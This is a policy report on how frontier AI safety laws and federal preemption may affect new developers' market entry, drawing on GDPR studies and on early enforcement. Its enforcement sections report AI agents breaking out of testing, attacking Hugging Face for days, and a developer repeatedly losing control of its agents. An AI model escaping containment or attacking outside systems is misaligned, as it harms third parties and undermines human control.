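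According to the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new federal official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a modified model counts as new. If the official met the deadline, developers would have about six months of their year-long compliance period left to act on the final rules.

Newcomers could benefit from the largest developers' experience with verifiers. Only the largest developers would need a verifier at first, so they would pay to find out what evidence satisfies one. A smaller firm that later grew into the top tier could copy what worked, provided that verifiers or officials published it. But AI guidance may go out of date much faster than guidance on heart valves, and start-ups have to understand the rules before they can benefit from them. *Exploring Impediments Imposed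 by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, which looks at medical software, found that a lack of knowledge can keep firms out of the market, especially start-ups.

### Stopping careless rivals from undercutting careful ones

Under a voluntary code, a firm that pays for safeguards can be undercut by one that doesn't. Suppose two start-ups can each serve a customer for $100 a year, and filtering out dangerous requests adds $10. A start-up that skips the filtering can charge $105 and make a profit, but one that filters would lose $5 on every customer at that price. If the law requires both to filter, neither can charge less than $110 for long. The careful start-up still pays for its safeguards but no longer loses customers to a rival that skips them.

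The law may also require things that the careful firm would not have done by choice, such as filing reports. Let F be what it costs the firm to comply and S the part it would have spent anyway. The firm gains from the law if

profit it no longer loses to careless rivals > F − S.

Suppose a careful start-up already spends $4 million a year on safeguards and the law raises this to $6 million. The start-up gains only if it keeps more than $2 million a year in profit that careless rivals would have taken. A firm that would have spent nothing on safeguards has to recover the full $6 million.

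This benefit disappears if the law exempts careless rivals. Two start-ups below the $500 million limit in California's S.B. 53 can compete much as they did before the law, because most safety duties remain voluntary for both. The exemption gives small developers a cost advantage over large ones, but the least careful start-up gains the most from it. Extending the duties to every start-up would solve that problem but impose the fixed costs the exemption was meant to avoid.

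The state laws only partly equalise costs among developers above the limit. They require each developer to follow its own framework, so a developer can still save money by promising less than its competitors. Rules that set a minimum level of safety would let developers compete on more equal terms. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk sets such a minimum, and the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements might do so too.

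### One rule in place of many

Trade groups argue that differing state laws hurt small firms most, because the legal work for each state costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. If learning and following each state's rules cost $200,000, a firm would spend $600,000 to cover three states. That would be a tenth of the budget of a start-up with $6 million, but a negligible expense for Google.

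Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association expects preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, to save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The industry's headline estimate does not measure what small developers spend on compliance.

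The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Very few concerned frontier safety, and the three frontier laws that states had passed by December 2026 are similar, with the same compute threshold and revenue limit. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported in December 2025 that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was proposing to replace the RAISE Act's text with S.B. 53's, word for word. The final law kept some differences, but a large developer can handle most of the differences between states by following the strictest version of each rule, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois's annual audit. A start-up below the revenue limit avoids most of the duties in all three states.

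The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on how companies use AI, since these can apply to start-ups that build products on someone else's model. The trade association asked Connecticut's governor to veto S.B. 5, a broad AI bill, saying it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. The FRONTIER Act, however, would leave many such laws in place. The July version would displace state rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but preserve general laws, rules for firms that use AI, and protections for minors. It would therefore unify the rules that already differ least and affect small firms least.

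### The preemption fight up to December 2026

Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws but has not done so. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

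An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict, and EPIC replied that the agency had no power to do this.

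Federal pressure may still have influenced states. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter about it. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah among the administration's main tactics. Such a campaign may be worse for a new developer than either a federal law or a settled set of state laws, because the developer cannot tell which rules will survive.

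In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, which could have displaced all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July they released the FRONTIER Act, which had a narrower preemption clause but still targeted those three laws. Obernolte promised the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

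Trahan's update of 19 November changed the clause to "floor preemption". The federal law would override state laws that protect the public less than it does, but leave more protective ones in force. The table compares the two versions.

| | July bill | November update |
|---|---|---|
| State safety rule stricter than the federal one | Displaced | Survives |
| State safety rule weaker than the federal one | Displaced | Displaced |
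| State with no frontier law | Federal rule applies | Federal rule applies |
| What a national developer follows | One set of rules | The federal rules and any stricter state rules |

A federal floor would give customers in every state the same minimum assurance, which might increase their trust, but it would not guarantee developers a single set of rules. It would also start new disputes about which laws are "more protective". For example, a state law might set a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but require a weaker audit.

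Trahan had not released the bill's full text by the end of November. The current Congress ends in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

Even a truly single rule could be worse for some newcomers than the differing state laws it replaced. The July bill would classify some developers as large even though their revenue is below the states' threshold, and would require them to have a framework and an annual audit that no state requires of them.

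### Public computing and regulatory sandboxes

Legislators can also help newcomers directly. S.B. 53 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others cheaper access to computing power. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and it can do its work only if the legislature funds it. CalCompute is still being planned, so it cannot have helped anyone enter the market yet.

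If the state builds CalCompute, it is more likely to help firms behind the frontier than frontier developers. At $2 an hour, the $2.5 million that planning is expected to cost would pay for 1.25 million hours of chip time, less than 2% of the roughly 69 million hours needed to reach 10^26 operations. A start-up could still adapt an open-weight model or test a new training method on a far smaller budget than a frontier developer's.

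The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. As passed in 2024, the Act required every member state to have at least one running by August 2026. Small firms get priority and generally pay nothing. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines for breaking the Act, though it must still pay for any harm it causes. The company also receives a report on its work in the sandbox, which it can use to show that it complies with the Act.

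There seems to be no published evidence yet that an AI Act sandbox has brought a new model developer to market. The sandboxes are mainly for AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants, so they are more likely to help a start-up that builds on another firm's model than one that trains its own.

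## Methods for measuring entry effects, and results from other industries

To learn whether a rule helped or hindered new firms, researchers have to estimate how many would have entered the market without it. They infer that number from earlier years, from firms the rule did not cover, or from what firms and investors say and do. The best-studied digital case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Most studies found less investment or fewer new products afterwards, though critics dispute some of the figures. Frontier AI is much harder to study because so few firms reach the frontier in any year.

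### What researchers can count

Counting new firms is the most direct way to measure entry, but company registers include firms that never sell anything and omit founders who gave up before registering. New products are more numerous, so a change in their number is easier to detect, although one firm can release dozens. Exits mainly show how a rule affects firms already in the market. A rule can deter entrants without driving out existing firms, because an existing firm has already paid its development costs and will stay if its revenue covers the cost of compliance, while a newcomer's revenue has to cover development costs as well.

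Investment reacts sooner than the number of firms, because investors turn founders down long before the missing companies show up in firm counts. But some of the lost investment might have gone to start-ups that would have failed anyway. Market shares show whether large firms gained on small ones, and they can shift even if no firm enters or leaves. Time to market, which Stern measured for medical devices, shows how long a rule delays the firms that get through it, but leaves out firms that never applied.

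### How researchers estimate the effect of a rule

Researchers mostly use four designs, and each depends on an assumption that they can only partly check.

| Design | Assumption | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing affected and unaffected groups before and after a rule | Without the rule, both groups would have changed at the same rate | Choosing an "unaffected" group that the rule also affects |
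| Looking for clusters of firms just below a size limit | Without the limit, firm sizes would be spread smoothly around it | Treating a cluster of existing firms as evidence about firms that never entered |
| Measuring share-price reactions to news about a rule | The news surprised investors, and nothing else important happened that day | Finding no effect because investors had already expected the rule |
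| Surveying firms | The firms that reply resemble the others and answer accurately | Asking only firms that survived |

The most common method, difference-in-differences, compares changes before and after a law with changes in a group the law doesn't cover. Suppose European start-ups sign 100 funding deals per month before a law takes effect and 90 per month afterwards, while American start-ups go from 200 to 220. American deals grew by 10%, so the researcher assumes that European deals would have grown to 110 without the law and attributes the missing 20 to it, a fall of 18%. But if 10 of the 20 additional American deals used money that the law had driven out of Europe, American deals would otherwise have grown by only 5%. The true shortfall would then be 15 deals out of 105, or 14%.

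Measuring how firms cluster just below a known size threshold works best where their duties change sharply at that threshold, as they do in France at 50 employees. This method can show that firms hold back their growth, but its data don't include people who never started a company.

Share prices are even less direct evidence of effects on entry. If a large developer's shares rise on the day a legislature passes a safety law, investors may expect the law to keep rivals out, or they may have feared a stricter one. Most potential entrants have no publicly traded shares, so researchers cannot check whether investors expect the law to hurt them.

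Researchers can use surveys to reach small private firms and ask about abandoned products, which no public record shows. But firms that dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

The GDPR limits how organisations collect, store and use the personal data of people in the EU. They must, for example, delete data on request and report breaches quickly. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Unlike the American frontier laws, the GDPR has no revenue threshold that exempts most start-ups. It also covers foreign firms that serve people in the EU.

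Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left around the time the GDPR took effect. Within a few quarters about a third of the available apps had gone. The number of new apps also fell by 47.2%.

The researchers could not find an unaffected group to compare these apps with. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, but the share was also between 37.7% and 50% for developers in each of six other countries, including India and Japan. The law may have driven out foreign apps too, since many had European users, or something else may have affected apps everywhere.

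University of Oxford researchers (2022) suggested that Google's removal of outdated apps might explain some of the exits attributed to the GDPR. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then carried out its first major purge of outdated apps. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. The researchers did not deny that the GDPR made some apps unviable, but thought that Janßen and colleagues had probably overestimated its effect on exits.

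Janßen and colleagues considered other changes to Google's policies, but not this one. Their best evidence that the law contributed is that 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive information, such as the user's location, left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of apps that did not. Developers whose apps ask for such information face more risk from a privacy law, but Google was also removing apps that handled personal data without a privacy policy.

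The finding on new apps is stronger, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have been the cause. But a worldwide slowdown in app development would have produced the same pattern. New apps in Google's store averaged about 60,000 a quarter in 2020, down from roughly 200,000 before the GDPR. That could be a lasting effect of the law or a sign that the market was maturing. The 47.2% is therefore a fair measure of how far entry fell after the law, but it is uncertain how much of the fall the law caused.

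Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This is good evidence that the law deterred some products, but the survey cannot show how many because it did not reach developers who had left the market.

### Venture investment in Europe

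Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States. Their first draft, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), covered only the first four months after GDPR took effect. They later extended the data back to 2014 and forward to April 2019. INFORMS, which published the final article, gives its main results in a press release, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

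A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated American from European investors. A later version with the same title (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also changed the comparison.

| Version | Data | Comparison | Change in the EU after the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | July 2017 to September 2018 | American ventures | 17.6% fewer deals a week |
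| 2021 article | January 2014 to April 2019 | American ventures | 26.1% fewer deals a month |
| June 2025 follow-up | 2014 to 2019 | American ventures | 20.6% fewer deals led by American investors; 13.0% fewer by EU investors, which was not statistically significant |
| Later follow-up | 2014 to 2019 | Industries that use less data, and the same industries in the United States | 19.2% fewer funding rounds in data-heavy industries with American investors and no EU ones |

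The results in the 2021 article are consistent with a barrier to entry. According to INFORMS, deals fell by 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and by about 31% for those that relied heavily on data. The falls were larger in the first six months than in the next six, so part of the effect may have come from uncertainty about a new law. The data end less than a year after the GDPR took effect, which is too soon to show whether investment recovered.

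Using American ventures as the comparison group has the weakness described above. If American investors responded to the GDPR by investing at home, deals rose in the United States as they fell in the EU, and the difference between the two overstates Europe's loss. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Jia, Jin and Wagman found a similar fall when they compared the EU with countries other than the United States.

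A European recession would reduce deals there whether or not the GDPR had any effect. In the latest design, Jin and colleagues therefore compared data-heavy European industries with other European industries, then checked whether the same gap had opened in the United States. A shock that hit all European start-ups equally would not affect the result. The method still assumes that nothing other than the GDPR hurt data-heavy industries in Europe alone.

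The follow-ups make it harder to say how much money start-ups lost, though they did not overturn the original finding. Jia and colleagues found that the chance of American and European investors funding a venture together rose by about 37%, mainly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. An American fund that would once have invested alone might now follow a European investor. The number of rounds without a European investor would then fall, even though the start-up still got its money.

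Recent work on statistical methods gives another reason to be cautious about exact percentages. Researchers often analyse the logarithm of the number of deals or dollars so that they can interpret changes as percentages. Zero has no logarithm, so many add one to every number first, but the result can then depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether they count money in dollars or in millions. In *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 46 papers that used such methods. Modest changes altered whether 14% to 37% of the estimates behind the papers' main claims were statistically significant. The problem is most relevant to studies of rare events. The 2018 draft counted deals by country and week, so a small country could easily have none in a given week.

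### Customers who dropped smaller suppliers

A rule that treats every supplier alike can still help large suppliers if customers consider them safer. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

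A week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep big vendors than small ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both figures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, vendor use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher.

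The result therefore depends heavily on when the data end. A study with data only to June 2018 would have found a large gain for the leading vendors and missed that most of it later disappeared. The recovery also does not prove that the law was harmless. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, and websites may have gone back to smaller vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the rules. Vendor use had also been growing for years before the GDPR, which could have hidden a lasting effect.

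Johnson and colleagues did not measure entry, but they suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because those vendors offered better products or lower legal risk. AI customers worried about their own liability might do the same, even if the law exempts start-ups from all its duties.

### Profits and production costs

The GDPR seems to have cost the average established firm little. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) used data on 276,638 patent-holding firms outside the EU to compare firms in industries that sold a large share of their output to European consumers with firms in industries that sold less. After the law took effect, profits fell by 2.1% at the more exposed technology firms but sales did not change, so the likely cause is higher costs rather than lost customers. Across all the industries they studied, which included manufacturing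 and mining, they found no significant effect.

The effect on technology firms was no longer statistically significant from 2019, and the firms' one-off expenses had risen. Both findings are consistent with firms paying a fixed, one-time cost to update their systems. Frey and Presidente do not claim that the law caused the fall, because exposure to European consumers may be correlated with something they could not observe. Their database also covers mostly large, old and productive firms. It cannot be used to count entrants, because a firm that has existed for years may first appear when the database expands.

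In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used unusually detailed records from a large cloud-computing company, covering 2015 to 2021, to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

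In a version revised in February 2026, the researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data. Storing data accounts for only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, so the combined cost of the two rose by 3.9%. Data and computing are in turn a small part of firms' total spending, so total production costs rose by between 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software. Larger firms had smaller cost increases.

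These figures are consistent with the large falls in new apps and venture deals. Demirer and colleagues measured variable costs, which grow with the amount of data a firm uses. They left out fixed costs such as legal advice and product redesign, which matter more to a small entrant. Studies of average costs at existing firms can therefore miss most of a rule's effect on entry.

### Did the lost products matter?

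Losing many products does not always do much harm. About a third of the apps in Google's store left around the time of the GDPR, but they accounted for only about 3.3% of use, so most people would not have noticed.

The new apps that never appeared may have been a greater loss. Use of new apps relative to the size of the market fell by 45.3%, almost as much as entry, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%. Janßen and colleagues reasoned that if developers could predict which apps would succeed, the law would mainly have deterred the ones with poor prospects, and entry would have fallen much more than use. Developers apparently could not predict this, so the law deterred future successes as well as failures.

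Using a model of how people choose between apps, the researchers removed 47.2% of the apps at random and estimated that users' benefit from apps would eventually be 32% lower than without the GDPR. The estimate allows for people switching to similar apps. But it treats the whole fall in entry as an effect of the law, so if the law caused only half of that fall, the loss would be much smaller.

The larger omission is that none of the main studies includes an estimate of what the added privacy protection was worth, to set against the losses. Privacy improved a little on one measure. About half of the apps launched before the GDPR asked for at least one sensitive permission, compared with 44% of those launched after it, though the share had already been falling. According to an undated review on the website of the law firm Clifford Chance, the law raised formal privacy standards, but users'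 stronger rights only partly made them better off.

In frontier AI the protection would be even harder to value, because it would mostly consist of preventing rare disasters. Suppose a safety law costs the public $50 million a year in lost products and eliminates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The law's expected benefit is $100 million a year, twice its cost, but in most decades nobody would see any benefit, and a study of entry would measure only the lost products.

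As the apps also show, a rule can keep products from appearing without anyone normally noticing. In a working paper reported by UCLA Anderson Review, Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao found that the drug companies most exposed to the GDPR ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials after it took effect. These mid-stage trials test whether a drug works. Some of the missing trials might have led to valuable medicines, but most drugs at that stage fail.

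### Comparing voluntary and mandatory rules in one industry

Neither the GDPR studies nor the study of Responsible Care compares a voluntary standard with a legal one. Before the GDPR, firms in the EU had to follow national laws based on a 1995 directive, so the GDPR studies compare a stricter law with a milder one. The Responsible Care study compares members of a voluntary code with firms outside it, and neither group faced a legal version of the code.

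The ideal study would compare how many firms entered one industry in places where a standard was voluntary and in places where the same standard was compulsory. No study seems good enough to settle the question. Two have designs close to this, but both concern what firms tell customers, and neither measures how many firms entered.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied restaurants in Los Angeles County in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). From 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a hygiene grade on a card. Some cities required restaurants to display the card, while others left the choice to the owner. Hygiene scores rose under both arrangements, which suggests that a voluntary scheme can work when customers assume that a restaurant with no card on display got a poor grade. But a public inspector had graded every restaurant, whereas a developer that describes its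 own safety work has had no such inspection.

Alan Mathios, in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994. Under the voluntary system, low-fat dressings carried labels and most high-fat ones did not. Once every dressing had to have a label, those with the most fat lost market share. The law thus changed sales by revealing fat content that some makers had chosen not to disclose. A law that made every AI developer publish a safety framework might have a similar effect. But even a study that counted new brands of salad dressing would be a poor guide to the effect of expensive tests and audits on market entry, because a nutrition label is cheap.

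### How many years of data a frontier study would need

The GDPR studies had data on millions of apps and thousands of venture deals. Frontier AI may have only one or two entrants a year, and such small numbers vary a lot by chance.

Suppose two firms a year normally reach the frontier, and a law might halve that rate. Over *T* years, the expected number of entrants is 2*T* if the law has no effect and *T* if it halves entry. If firms enter independently, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events.

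A researcher who knows the earlier rate can then choose a cut-off, *c*, and conclude that the law reduced entry if no more than *c* firms enter. By convention, *c* should be low enough that a harmless law has at most a 5% chance of being blamed, which is the significance level. The power of the test is the chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers usually want at least 80%. In symbols, *c* is the largest number for which

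P(*c* or fewer entrants, when 2*T* are expected) ≤ 5%,

and the power is

P(*c* or fewer entrants, when *T* are expected).

| Years of data | Entrants expected if the law has no effect | Cut-off | Chance of detecting that entry has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None low enough | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 14% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 79% |
| 11 | 22 | 14 | 85% |

Even if the law cut entry in half, a very large effect, the researcher would need about eleven years of data to detect it. No result would be significant after one year, because even a year without entrants has a 14% chance of happening if the law does nothing. If the law cut entry by a fifth, the test would need about 70 years of data.

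The example is also too optimistic because it assumes that the researcher knows the normal rate of entry. If the researcher had to estimate that rate from the years before the law, the test would need about 18 years of data on each side of the law, which is longer than the frontier AI industry has existed. The rate would also have to stay constant except for the law's effect, but the rising cost of training would probably reduce entry under any law. Legislators are also unlikely to leave a law unchanged for eleven years.

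If a study finds no significant fall in entry in the first few years, that is therefore almost no evidence that frontier safety laws don't reduce entry. A year or two without a new frontier developer would not be good evidence that the laws keep firms out, either.

Researchers can learn more from events that happen more often. If 20 firms a year began supplying models behind the frontier, researchers could detect a halving of that rate with a little over a year of data, and a 20% fall with about seven years. Funding rounds and new models are even more frequent. But most small developers are exempt from the main duties in the American state laws, so a change in their numbers might have little to do with those laws.

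Researchers can also study entry effects without counting entrants. Developers could report what they spend on compliance, and investors could say whether a safety law had ever led them to turn down a start-up. A regulator could start collecting this information before its rules took effect, to give researchers a baseline.

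## What can be observed since frontier AI laws took effect

The public record does not yet show whether frontier AI laws have changed how many firms enter the market. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026, but the best available count of frontier developers stops just before August 2025. Most of the evidence since then is indirect, consisting of lists of signatories, investigations, and statements by companies and investors with a stake in the rules.

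### Developers above the compute thresholds

The only direct measure of entry available for frontier AI is the number of developers that have passed a compute threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 models from 12 developers up to mid-2025 that it estimates took at least 10^25 training operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The table groups the developers by the year each announced its first such model.

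| Year | Start-ups | Established companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI and Inflection (US) | Google (US) |
| 2024 | Anthropic and xAI (US), Mistral (France), Zhipu, now Z.ai (China) | Meta and Nvidia (US), ByteDance (China), Aramco (Saudi Arabia) |
| First half of 2025 | None | Huawei (China) |

The start-ups relied on outside investors, including large technology companies such as Microsoft, which backed both OpenAI and Inflection. The established companies could pay for training with money from their other businesses.

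Eight developers crossed the threshold in 2024, but only one did in the first half of 2025, before the EU's duties began. Some firms may have held back because the EU had enacted the AI Act in June 2024 and they knew the duties were coming. But many of the firms that could afford to train such a model had already done so, so fewer were left to follow. A researcher who compared 2024 with 2026 might therefore blame the laws for a decline that had started earlier.

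The count is also uncertain. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI estimated some of it from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's estimate for Aramco's model is only 10% above the threshold. Epoch also found 22 models that might exceed the threshold but probably don't, and some could be from developers missing from the table.

Far fewer developers had passed 10^26 operations, the American threshold. By mid-2025, xAI had clearly done so with Grok 3. Anthropic may have done so with Claude Opus 4, but Epoch AI calls the compute estimate speculative and gives a range from half to twice the threshold. There seems to be no comparable count of developers for 2026. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but a handful of leading developers could produce them all.

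A cluster of models trained with just under 10^25 floating-point operations would suggest that developers were avoiding the duties the EU imposes above that threshold. Epoch AI's list can't show whether such a cluster exists, because it leaves out models below the threshold. Six of the listed models are no more than 20% above it, but five of those came out before the EU enacted the AI Act, when their developers had little reason to stay below the threshold.

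### Who signed the EU code

Kroet (2025) reports that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice in August 2025. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The Commission doesn't explain the difference. A company that is no longer listed may still be selling models, or may never have supplied a general-purpose model covered by the code.

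The signatories include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but also small firms such as Pleias, LINAGORA, Dweve, Open Hippo and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Signing commits most of these small firms to much less than Google, because the safety chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models. The others mainly agree to document their models and have a copyright policy. Their participation suggests that small firms find these commitments acceptable, but it is almost no evidence of what the safety duties cost.

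The choices of the twelve developers that had passed 10^25 operations are more informative. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Mistral is the most relevant to market entry because it is relatively small and accepted the full safety chapter. But it had crossed the threshold before the duties existed, so its signature shows that a developer already in the market was willing to stay under the rules.

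Meta declined to sign. The other six developers in the table are not on the Commission's list either, but some of them may not sell a model that powerful in the EU, so their absence isn't necessarily a refusal. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If firms signed mainly for the lighter scrutiny signatories can expect, their signatures are weaker evidence that they found the code easy to follow.

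### Frameworks published under S.B. 53

The leading American developers publish safety frameworks, as S.B. 53 requires, but they were already doing so before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) found in November 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one. By the companies' own account, two of the five had substantially put their frameworks into practice. A framework from a developer that had never published one would be better evidence that the law had an effect.

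California does not seem to publish a list of the companies it treats as large frontier developers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), still described which companies the rules should cover as a choice for the state in November 2026. Without a list, outsiders can't tell how many newcomers must meet the full set of duties, or whether any company has reached the revenue threshold since the law took effect.

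### Delayed and withheld models

No developer seems to have publicly blamed S.B. 53 or the EU's systemic-risk duties for delaying or withholding a model. Meta's decision to keep its multimodal models out of the EU came before those duties applied. The federal government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not come from a frontier safety law.

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and the company had already slowed its Astra model because of critical cyber risk. OpenAI cited safety rather than regulation, which is plausible because its models had recently broken out of a test and hacked Hugging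 Face. However, California began investigating that incident the same month, so legal pressure may also have contributed.

A pause may be harder for a newcomer than for a leader. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leading developers are in a position to ease off. This is one person's opinion, but a start-up does have to keep paying for staff and computing while it waits.

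A company's stated reason for a delay is weak evidence of the actual cause, because the company may blame regulators to hide a disappointing model or avoid blaming them to gain their goodwill.

### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined anyone under its frontier AI law. The main duties in New York and Illinois had not begun by December 2026.

| Date | Action | Target |
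|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges a breach of S.B. 53 | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | California announces a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | California serves a subpoena | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | The EU's AI Office requests information | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November 2026 | California sues | OpenAI |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | The EU may open formal proceedings | OpenAI and Anthropic |

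The February allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that this model had reached that risk level without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a law that requires a developer to follow rules it wrote itself.

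The Hugging Face attack did not trigger S.B. 53's disclosure rules. California's Department of Justice investigated anyway and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in mid-November, and no court has yet ruled on the state's allegations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of other incidents, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over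 AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which have no $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up exempt from most of S.B. 53, including its paperwork, could therefore still be sued if unsafe testing led to its agents attacking someone.

The EU's case could matter more for entry because it may decide when a developer's duties begin. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The topics were security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December the Commission said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026,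 *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents, which happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, a newcomer would have to spend money on compliance while still testing its model, before it had anything to sell. OpenAI has asked California for a similar change, extending S.B. 53 to models during training and evaluation. OpenAI was already rewriting its own safety rules, so the change would probably cost it less than it would cost a developer that had to set up monitoring from scratch, unless the revenue limit exempted that developer.

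Regulators are not known to have targeted a small developer in either place. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models. This suggests a newcomer behind the frontier runs little risk of early enforcement. But OpenAI and Anthropic also drew regulators' attention because they had disclosed serious incidents, and regulators might pursue a small developer just as firmly after a similar incident.

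### The gap between closed and open-weight models

A market is presumably more open if followers can stay close to the leaders. Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills, which suggests that the best open-weight developers can. The Next Web also describes open models, many of them Chinese, as only months behind the closed frontier, though in an account of the views of Chris Lehane, head of global affairs at OpenAI, which competes with those models.

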